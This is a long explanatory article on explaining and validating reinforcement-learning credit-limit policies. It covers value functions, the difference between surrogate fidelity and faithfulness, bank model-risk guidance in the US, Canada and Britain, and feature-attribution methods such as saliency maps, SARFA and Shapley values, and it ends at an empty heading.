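# Explaining and validating reinforcement-learning policies and value functions

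## Policies, value functions and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. One such program beat the world champion at Go, and researchers have since tried the same methods on robot control, pricing and lending. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for picking an action in each situation, and usually a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. Both are now mostly neural networks, made up of thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the attempt to explain, in terms people can follow, why such a system acts as it does. Engineers want these explanations to help them find faults. Banks also want them because, under model-risk standards, they are expected to have someone independent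 check the models they use for lending.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent, meaning the program that acts, observes a state s (a description of the situation), takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from step t as the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

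Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, while a γ near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight. γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues for another step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 looks roughly ten steps ahead.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Three quantities describe how good its choices are:

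- Vπ(s), the state value, is the expected return from s when π chooses every action.
- Qπ(s, a), the action value, is the expected return from taking a in s and letting π choose from then on.
- Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), the advantage, is how much better or worse a is than what π would do on average.

Since a return is just the first reward plus the discounted remainder, the value of one state follows from the values of the states that can come next. This is the Bellman equation:

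Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Vπ(s′)]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E averages over the possible next states. For the best possible policy, the largest action value available in s′ replaces Vπ(s′). The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the equation when estimates are put into it, and much of reinforcement learning consists of reducing this error.

### An invented example: credit-card limits

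Take an invented bank with an invented policy for credit-card limits. Each month the policy may raise, hold or cut the limit on an account. The reward is the month's income less the month's losses to defaults, and the discount factor is 0.9. For one particular account the figures for holding and raising are these:

| Choice | Income per month | Default losses per month | Net per month | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
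| Hold for ever | 13 | 3 | 10 | Q(hold) = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 |
| Raise once, then hold | 20 | 8 | 12 | Q(raise) = 12/(1 − 0.9) = 120 |

The Bellman equation confirms the second value: 12 now, plus 0.9 × 120 from next month on, makes 120. Under a policy that always holds, the account's state value is 100 and raising has an advantage of 20. (A monthly discount of 0.9 is far steeper than any real bank's cost of money. It makes income a year away count for only 28 per cent of its face value, but it keeps the sums short.)

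Q(hold) = 100 assumes that the bank never raises the limit. If the policy would raise it next month anyway, holding now only delays the increase by a month, and the value of holding is 10 + 0.9 × 120 = 118. Raising is therefore worth either 20 or 2 more than holding, depending on what the policy does afterwards, so an explanation that quotes the gap is ambiguous unless it states which policy is followed afterwards.

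In *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025) describe two policies they developed at Advanzia Bank, using simulated data that mimic German card customers. The state is five numbers: the customer's current probability of default, the share of the limit in use, the three-month trend in that share, the limit as a fraction of the maximum, and the cumulative default probability over twelve months. The policy can leave the limit unchanged or raise it by one of nine steps, up to 40 per cent, but it cannot lower it. In one version, the five numbers pass through two layers of 128 units, then the network splits into a branch that outputs V and a branch that outputs an advantage for each action. This network is tiny by current standards, but it still has more than 17,000 adjustable weights.

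### Why a policy is harder to explain than a prediction

A credit score is a prediction about one event. For example, a model might estimate that a customer has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting within the year, and at the end of the year the bank learns how accurate its scores were. Explaining the score means connecting the model's inputs to that one output.

The reason for raising a limit is mostly what is expected to happen later. Of the 120 in the example, 12 arrives this month and 108 later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) argues that explanation methods designed for ordinary prediction neglect this sequence, and that delayed rewards make the timing especially hard to recover. A list of influential inputs, such as low card use and a clean payment record, doesn't show which future outcomes the policy's choice depends on. Which policy is better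 can also depend on the horizon. Over 24 simulated months, one of Bousoulas and Grassitelli's policies made €349,000 and the other €312,000, but from the twelfth month on the second earned about €27,000 a month, compared with €24,000 for the first.

A policy also changes the data it will later receive. Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, cite a controlled trial in which a large Turkish bank raised credit limits for randomly chosen customers. Borrowing rose by 0.11 lira in the first quarter for every lira of extra limit. A customer's account next month therefore depends partly on what the policy does this month. Limit changes also affect the whole portfolio, because each one alters the provisions (money set aside against expected losses) that the bank must take into account in its next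 round of decisions. To train a policy that raises or holds limits at a Latin American app company, Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues first had to build a simulator of how customers would respond.

Then there is the matter of checking. Nobody can look up the true value of an account in the month the policy acts. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train value functions, does not wait for it. After each step it nudges the estimate by a fraction η of the Bellman error:

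V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target, r + γV(s′), includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so the average error can be zero even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose that after the raise, losses on the invented account are 8 a month for a year and then jump to 16. The true value of raising is then about 97, and the bank should have held. But during the first year the monthly reward averages 12, so the target is 12 + 0.9 × 120 = 120 and the average error is zero. Waiting solves only part of the problem, because the bank eventually sees what the raise brought in but never sees what holding would have brought in on the same account.

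Bousoulas and Grassitelli call the validation of such agents "particularly challenging" because of the randomness in the policies, the dependence of each decision on earlier ones, and the influence of hand-adjusted rewards. To address this, they compared both policies with a conventional optimiser, which made €458,000 from the same simulated customers. The comparison is a useful check on how well the policies learned, but it doesn't test whether real customers behave like the simulated ones.

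### Three questions, and how the surveys sort them

Someone who asks for an explanation of the bank's policy may want to know why it raised this limit this month, or what it does across all accounts. They may instead want to know what outcomes the value estimate predicts, how much of the 120 is income and how much is losses, and when each should arrive. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. A customer with a complaint has little use for a description of the whole policy, and a validator who has read a hundred explanations of single decisions may still not know what the policy does to customers who have just lost their jobs.

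The question "Why this action?" is ambiguous. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, borrow from philosophy and psychology the point that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that the unspoken alternative determines which causes count as an answer. If someone asks why the policy raised a customer's limit rather than holding it, the answer is that an extra 7 a month in income outweighs an extra 5 in losses. If they ask why it raised this customer's limit rather than a neighbour's, the answer has to cite a difference between the two accounts.

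Rachum and colleagues also point to a gap between explaining a single action and explaining a whole policy. They imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for a tenth of all queries. The song is fine, so no single play needs explaining, but the pattern does. They propose defining a behaviour as any function that turns a policy into a number, so that people can measure the pattern and then ask why the number is high. A bank could similarly measure its policy's tendency to raise credit limits in December for customers who are already close to them. Rachum and colleagues do not implement a method for explaining such behaviours.

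Surveys classify explanation methods in different ways. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, finds no agreed taxonomy and sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by whether the explanation concerns features of the input, critical moments in a run, influential training data, or the model itself. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide methods among agent model, reward, state and task, arguing that categories borrowed from general explainable AI ignore parts of the problem, such as reward, that ordinary prediction lacks.

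Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on trajectories (the record of one run) and 3 on the agent's objective. They have no separate category for the outcomes that a value estimate predicts. Saulières puts expected outcomes under the explanation of single actions, which is reasonable if a value is used only to justify a choice. For a bank, the value is also a forecast of profit and loss, and someone will want to check that forecast.

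Language models trained by reinforcement learning are also policies. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. However, researchers built most of the methods covered here for agents with clearly defined states and actions.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

All these schemes distinguish models that are readable as they stand from models that need an explanation added after training. *TREX* (2026) uses the common labels, intrinsic and post-hoc, and also separates global explanations of the whole policy from local explanations of one decision. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "interpretability" for the built-in property and "explainability" for the later operation. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) adds a middle group,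 in which the training algorithm has an added component that produces explanations during learning.

The simplest readable policy is a table of action values, like the one in the invented example, where anybody can see 120 beside "raise" and 100 beside "hold". Tables become impractical once the state is five continuous numbers, so the next options are small decision trees and lists of rules. A tree can also serve as a surrogate, a simpler model trained to copy a network. The tree is an explanation added afterwards if the bank still uses the network to make decisions, but if the bank uses the tree instead, the policy is readable by design.

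Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Rudin contends that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, and that a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent. Account records are this kind of data, so the argument has some force for credit limits. However, its evidence comes from one-off predictions, such as rearrest and failures in New York's electrical grid. The record looks less favourable for policies. Saulières describes tree surrogates that approach the network's performance only as they grow deeper and harder to read.

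### Fidelity and faithfulness

A bank that explains a network by means of something else needs to know how well the two match. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the original, while faithfulness is how far an explanation identifies what caused the output. Many writers use the words interchangeably. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats them as names for one broad idea with several competing formal definitions, and Cheng and colleagues list them as a single metric. The distinction matters because one can be high while the other is close to zero.

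Suppose the invented bank's network bases its decisions only on credit use, refusing a raise to every account that uses more than 80 per cent of its limit and granting one to all the others. An analyst fits a one-line surrogate that grants a raise unless the customer missed a payment this year. Heavy users of credit are mostly the same people who miss payments, so the surrogate agrees with the network on 970 of the last 1,000 accounts, a fidelity of 97 per cent. But the network doesn't use missed payments, as the analyst could discover by changing that input and seeing that the output stays the same. A customer who trusts the surrogate's rule could pay on time for a year, keep using 90 per cent of the limit, and still be refused a raise.

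In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead in this way, because correlated features can stand in for the ones the model uses. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that mentioned neither. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the explanation than after seeing the model itself. An explanation can also include a feature that the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the scores may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

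High fidelity does not show that the original model is good either, and a surrogate with high fidelity can still miss the part of the model that made it worth using. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Rudin holds that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, since it would then be the original model. This is compatible with Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof because they define fidelity as one minus the average disagreement over a given distribution of data. Two models can agree on every account in the bank's files but disagree on accounts unlike any in the files, and a policy that changes how the bank's customers borrow will keep producing accounts of that kind.

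## What model-risk standards ask for, and whether they cover reinforcement learning

A bank that uses a trained policy to set credit limits has to satisfy its supervisors as well as its own engineers. In the United States, the supervisors' expectations changed on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). With that bulletin, the OCC withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring.

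### The American guidance

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as fixed rules not based on such theory. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, and it can be high even for a sound model if people misuse it. For example, a bank would be misusing a policy trained to raise credit limits in good years if it used that policy in a recession to decide whose limits to cut.

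How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business rests on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). Suppose the invented bank tries its policy on 2,000 accounts with an average limit of $4,000, so that the policy controls $8 million of credit. Extending it to 200,000 similar accounts would raise that to $800 million and make the case for rigorous validation far stronger, even though the network hasn't changed. The agencies treat complexity, assumptions and data quality separately, as the model's inherent risk. They also ask banks to consider the combined risk of their models, because models depend on one another. For example, the policies that Bousoulas and Grassitelli built for Advanzia Bank take a customer's probability of default as an input, so an error in the bank's default model would directly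 affect its credit limits.

The agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These reviewers need relevant expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation for their findings to be acted on. Expertise may be the hardest requirement to meet for a reinforcement-learning policy, because a bank's validation team may have spent years on credit-default models without ever training a policy.

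Validation has three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that developers ran. At the invented bank, a reviewer would ask why the discount factor is 0.9 and why the reward counts only income and default losses. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the value function forecast a net 12 a month after a limit raise, the reviewer would check whether the accounts earned 12. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A policy will cause some of those changes itself, since customers with higher limits borrow more.

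The guidance discusses explanation under conceptual soundness. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that studying a model's theoretical construction may matter for some models, while for others "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. The agencies do not define interpretability measures, set a level that models must reach, or distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. A bank could therefore offer a surrogate with 97 per cent fidelity as evidence, and it would be up to the reviewer to ask whether the surrogate uses the same inputs as the network. Benchmarking requires no explanation of the model. Bousoulas and Grassitelli, for example, compared their policies with a conventional optimiser.

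The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The disclaimer follows a 2019 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule and that the Federal Reserve should have submitted it to Congress. SR 26-2 is also less prescriptive than SR 11-7, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. It lets the timing vary with the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

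The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if it has unusually many models or unusually complex ones. A neural network that sets credit limits for a whole card business could reasonably count as complex.

### Policies that banks have built

The clearest early case in lending used the mathematics of reinforcement learning without a neural network. *Managing Credit Lines and Prices for Bank One Credit Cards* (Trench, Pederson, Lau and colleagues, 2003) describes PORTICO, a system that chose interest rates and credit limits for individual cardholders. It modeled each account as a Markov decision process, estimated from the bank's records of purchases, payments and delinquency, and looked for the choices with the highest net present value. In tests lasting more than a year, it did better than the bank's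 existing method, and the paper estimated a possible gain of over $75 million a year.

Trading desks were the first to adopt deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy or value function is a neural network. In October 2020 RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, a platform that uses this method to execute clients' share orders. A large order moves the price against the client if it reaches the market all at once, so the program learns how to split the order over the day. The *Financial Times* reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using a program, LOXM, for similar work in European shares, after training it on billions of real and simulated trades.

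Order execution suits reinforcement learning because an order is finished within hours, the reward is a price that anyone can look up, and the desk gets thousands of new trials a week, while it may take a year to learn whether raising a credit limit was a mistake. Bousoulas and Grassitelli worked with simulated customers, and Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained their policy in a simulator, so neither paper documents a neural network setting limits for real cardholders.

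### Does a policy produce estimates?

Whether SR 26-2 applies to such systems depends first on whether they produce "quantitative estimates". A value function clearly does. When the invented bank's network outputs 120 for raising and 100 for holding, both numbers are forecasts of discounted profit, and choosing the larger is a trivial further step. PORTICO's net present values are also quantitative estimates.

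Many other training algorithms adjust a policy network directly and use a value function only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than usual. The bank can delete the value function before launch. The policy network that remains might output a probability of 0.8 for "raise" and 0.2 for "hold". The 0.8 is how often the program will choose to raise in that state. It doesn't estimate anything in the world, so no later event could show it to be wrong.

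The definition can cover a policy even after a bank deletes the value function, the part that makes forecasts. It includes a "system, or approach" as well as a method, which is broad enough to cover the simulator, the training run and the deleted value function along with the remaining network. A strict reading of "estimates" would put the policy out of scope once the value function was deleted, which would be an odd result. The exclusion for rule-based software doesn't apply either, because statistical theory underpins the design of a trained network, even though the network may always give the same answer to the same input. The same reasoning would apply to a decision tree that engineers had fitted to the network's choices, even though the finished tree looks like a list of rules.

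Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened, which is difficult when a policy outputs only an action, such as "raise". A validator can measure the profit that followed but has no prediction to compare it with. One remedy is to ask the bank to keep the value function, or fit a new one to the final policy, and treat its forecasts as part of the model.

### Is a credit-limit policy "agentic"?

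The second obstacle is a footnote in which the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 as "novel and rapidly evolving" but apply its principles to AI that is neither. They do not define "agentic" in the footnote. Reinforcement-learning researchers have called their programs agents for decades, so the word alone doesn't settle whether SR 26-2 covers reinforcement learning.

On a narrow reading, agentic AI means what the term now usually describes, which is language models that plan a task, use other software and carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. The invented policy takes a few numbers about an account and chooses from a short list of actions. It cannot send an email or decide to open a new account. The technique also isn't novel in the footnote's sense, since Bank One was using a Markov decision process to choose credit limits more than twenty years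 ago. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May 2026 that the guidance now applies narrowly to "traditional models and basic AI applications". Her remark is compatible with this reading but doesn't settle the matter. A network with five inputs might count as basic, but perhaps not if it was trained over millions of simulated months.

A broad reading starts from what the system is allowed to do. If the bank lets the policy change limits without anyone approving each change, it has handed over a decision, however the software works inside. The OCC came close to this view in November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for bank examiners. Following an executive order of that autumn, the bulletin uses "super intelligence" for everything that regulators used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) lists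 credit decisions among the activities covered and suggests classifying risk by possible consequences, by how much agency the bank has transferred and by the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. Its example is "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions", which could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Since the OCC counts a simple rules-based system as an agent, a policy network can be one too.

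The November framework leaves the April footnote in place. The OCC repeats that Bulletin 2026-13 applies to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and adds that the new framework is "more applicable" to those that are. A credit-limit policy could therefore come under either document, depending on how the bank uses it. It looks like a traditional model if it makes recommendations and credit officers decide, but the case for calling it agentic is much stronger if it carries out its own choices.

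The narrow reading seems closer to what the agencies meant in April, because they gave novelty as their reason for the exclusion. Under either reading, though, a bank has to decide for itself what a sensible validation would be, and an examiner may ask to see it. The April footnote leaves banks to work out controls for any tool outside the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework sets no new expectations for banks and that existing model-risk principles "may be instructive" for the systems it covers. Banks may adjust the frequency and independence of validation to suit how fast a system changes and how random its behaviour is.

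The status of agentic systems may change again. In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. In July a review by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described that request as planned.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's Guideline E-23 avoids both problems of scope. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI defines a model as something that processes input data to generate *results*, and it explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A policy that outputs only "raise" produces a result, so it meets this definition whether or not it contains an estimate, and the guideline does not exclude agents.

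OSFI also addresses the features that make reinforcement learning difficult. A model's risk rating takes into account its autonomy, complexity and effect on customers, so a policy that acts on its own gets closer scrutiny. OSFI expects institutions to consider explainability when they develop and review AI models, in proportion to the model's use and risk. It also recognises that some models reset their own parameters after launch, which institutions have to allow for in their monitoring.

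A policy can adjust itself after launch if the temporal-difference rule keeps running and updates the value estimates each month as new payments and defaults arrive. The network that a committee approved in January would then be somewhat different by June, without any engineer having decided to change it. Most banks could avoid this problem by freezing the policy, then retraining and revalidating it at fixed intervals, though it would then adapt more slowly to shifts in customers' behaviour.

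In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models in calculating their capital. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog essay on supervising AI agents, summarises the statement's five principles as identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants (measures that limit the damage when a model is weak). The PRA's definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so here too an action alone counts as output. British banks also have less room to rely on the exception for rules, because the PRA expects them to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to decision rules that are complex and matter to the business, even if those rules are not models.

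The PRA says little about explainability. It suggests that banks using new techniques may consider measures of interpretability and explainability when they judge a model's complexity. A policy that nobody can explain would therefore be rated more complex and face more demanding validation, but the PRA does not prohibit it. The PRA uses monitoring and change control to address models that recalibrate themselves, and it has no separate regime for autonomous decisions.

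Some British firms doubt that this approach will last. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a digest of regulatory news, quotes the Bank of England's account of meetings in February 2026, where firms said that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agentic systems multiply. They wanted supervisors to focus on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Their concern is large numbers of fast-changing agents, a problem that a bank with a single credit-limit policy, frozen between reviews, doesn't have.

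### Trading explanation for performance

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argue against applying explainability requirements too strictly. They observe that few existing rules mention explainability but many imply it. A bank that has to document how a model works, justify its design and have independent staff review it will struggle to do so with a deep network. Techniques for explaining these networks can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. If supervisors insisted on full compliance, they could prevent banks from using models that manage risk better than simpler ones do.

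The paper would allow some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks and adopt adequate safeguards. For models that determine regulatory capital, it suggests confining complex AI to certain kinds of risk or exposure, or subjecting its results to an output floor. The Basel III capital rules already have such a floor. A bank's own models cannot bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives, whether or not anyone understands the models. The paper also says supervisors should train their staff to assess AI.

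A credit-limit policy could have similar restraints. The invented bank might cap any raise at 10 per cent of the existing limit. With 200,000 accounts and an average limit of $4,000, the policy could then add at most $80 million of credit in one round. The bank can enforce this cap without explaining the network. But the cap only limits the size of an error and doesn't make it easier to find. A mistake repeated on every account would use up the whole $80 million, which is a lot of credit to extend for a bad reason.

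The argument also assumes that the opaque model performs better. Rudin disputes this for data such as account records, and the Advanzia results don't support it, because the conventional optimiser beat both learned policies. PORTICO did beat its bank's existing method, but it was a Markov decision process estimated from account records, with no deep network to explain. A bank that wants to use an opaque model on these grounds should therefore have to show that it outperforms the best simple alternative the bank can build.

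### The reasons a customer is owed

The law on credit decisions is less flexible. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through its Regulation B, entitles customers to reasons when a lender takes "adverse action" against them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, using AI changes none of a bank's legal obligations, though it may make an outcome harder to explain.

Cutting one customer's limit is normally adverse action, but cutting the limits of substantially all accounts in a class is not, nor is any action the bank takes because an account is inactive, delinquent or in default. Refusing a customer's request for a higher limit is also adverse action, but a bank does not have to explain why it never offered an increase that the customer didn't request. The Advanzia policies cannot lower a limit, so a bank using one of them to make unprompted offers would rarely have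 to send an adverse-action notice. The invented policy can cut limits, so a bank using it would have to send notices regularly.

The bank must notify the customer within 30 days after the action, and must either give its reasons or tell the customer of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must be specific. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, including the name of the agency that supplied the report.

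The commentary also requires the reasons to describe the factors that the bank actually considered, which is close to a legal demand for faithfulness. The surrogate described earlier attributed decisions to missed payments, but the network's decisions depended only on credit use. If the bank took the reasons in its refusal letters from that surrogate, a fidelity of 97 per cent would not be a defence, because every letter citing a missed payment would be false, even where the surrogate and the network agreed on the decision.

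Decisions are also harder to explain when the policy's inputs are themselves model outputs. Suppose the policy cuts a customer's limit mainly because their estimated probability of default has risen. A customer whose letter gives "probability of default" as the reason learns little more than that a score was too low. To give a specific reason, the bank would have to find what raised the estimate, such as new borrowing elsewhere, so it would have to explain both the policy and the model that produced the estimate.

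A validator needs more than the letter contains. The commentary lets a bank name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the customer, so "proportion of credit in use" is enough. A validator has to know how much that factor matters, in which direction, and whether its effect is the same for people who have just lost their jobs. The letter could also be accurate even if the policy is bad. If the value function forecasts twice the losses that heavy users of credit cause, credit use is still the true reason for the cut, and only a comparison with outcomes will expose the error. A policy may also earn what it forecast while the bank sends out letters that give the wrong reasons.

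The commentary accepts certain methods for choosing the principal reasons. In one, the bank compares the customer's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works for a traditional scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. A neural network has no such points, so the bank first needs another way to calculate how much each input contributed to the decision.

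## Attributing a decision to its inputs

Feature attribution methods score each input by its influence on a single output, such as a policy's decision to refuse a raise. Much of the early work on them in reinforcement learning concerned programs that play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Researchers could overlay the scores on the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map. The same methods work on a row of account data, and most of the objections to them also apply there.

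### Saliency maps

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compared a network's output on the real screen with its output on a slightly damaged copy. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and recorded how far the output moved. They repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down the screen, then coloured the screen by the results. Their agents produced both a policy and a value estimate, so each frame had two maps:

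Policy: S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Value: S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here I is the real frame, I′ is the blurred one, and u is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because it mainly makes the network less certain where something is, whereas a grey square would add new edges to the picture.

For the invented bank, the equivalent of blurring is replacing one number in an account's record with the average for all accounts. If replacing credit use lowers the value estimate from 120 to 110, the score is ½ × 10² = 50. A rise from 120 to 130 would also score 50. The score therefore shows that an input matters but not whether it helped or hurt the customer, which the bank has to get right in a refusal letter.

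The maps showed things that watching the games had not. One agent beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, its map was bright around its own paddle and dark around the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of a weak agent were dark around the ghosts it should have avoided. The researchers then checked the reward and found that it didn't penalise the agent for being caught.

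The researchers also ran a test with a known answer. They trained some agents with a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and others with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the maps showed the hint pixels clearly. Of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, 11 correctly picked the agent without hints as the more robust. After seeing the maps, 18 did.

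### Inputs that matter to the chosen action

An input can change the value of a state without affecting the choice of action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move and the white queen plays no part in the tactic. Removing the queen makes every move much worse, so older methods mark it as important.

Their alternative, SARFA, combines two measurements. The first, Δp, is how much the perturbation lowers the chosen action's value relative to the others. To calculate it, they convert the action values into shares that add up to 1, using P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. They then subtract the chosen action's share after the perturbation from its share before. The second is K = 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares of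 the other actions moved relative to one another. K is close to 1 if those shares stay in nearly the same proportions. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either one is low.

Suppose that cutting the limit on the invented account is worth 80, and write all the values in tens:

| Input replaced | Q(raise) | Q(hold) | Q(cut) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
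| None | 12 | 10 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Monthly spending | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit use | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Payment record | 12 | 10 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Spending has the largest effect on the value of raising, but it affects the other actions equally, so it scores zero. Credit use scores highest because it makes raising better than holding.

The scores also depend on the unit of money. With the same values written as 120, 100 and 80, credit use scores 0.67 and the payment record 0.09. A bank using SARFA would need to choose a unit and justify the choice.

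Puri and colleagues had forty chess players solve puzzles with or without the maps, which came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Players solved 57 per cent of puzzles with no map and 72 per cent with SARFA's maps. With maps from two earlier methods, they solved only 41 per cent (Greydanus and colleagues' method) and 25 per cent (Iyer and colleagues' method). The paper's text describes this last kind of map as marginally better than no map, which is inconsistent with its own figures. The result for SARFA is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the maps reflect how Stockfish found the move, because highlighting the right pieces would help players either way.

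SARFA also changes one input at a time, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge may give incorrect maps when inputs are related. Suppose a policy refuses a raise if the customer either missed a payment or is in arrears, and both are true of one customer. Changing either fact alone doesn't change the refusal, so both score zero.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values solve this problem by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. For example, in a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties make a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

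To explain a policy, the inputs take the place of the players. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, C runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known.

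Suppose the invented policy has two inputs, credit use and whether the customer missed a payment this year. For one account with low credit use and a missed payment, the chances of a raise are:

| Inputs known | Chance of a raise |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Credit use only | 0.7 |
| Missed payment only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.5 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each contribution is the average of two changes:

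Credit use: ½ [(0.7 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.3)] = +0.25

Missed payment: ½ [(0.3 − 0.4) + (0.5 − 0.7)] = −0.15

The contributions add up to 0.10, which is exactly the difference between this account's chance of a raise and the policy's average of 0.4. This is one of Shapley's conditions. The others are that inputs with identical effects get equal credit, that an input with no effect gets none, and that contributions combine in proportion when games are combined. He proved that no other way of dividing the total meets all of them.

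The signs are useful for a refusal letter because they show that only the missed payment counted against this customer. But this method compares the customer with the average account, whereas the scorecard method compares them with applicants who only just passed, so the two methods could rank the same factors differently.

### Action, return and prediction

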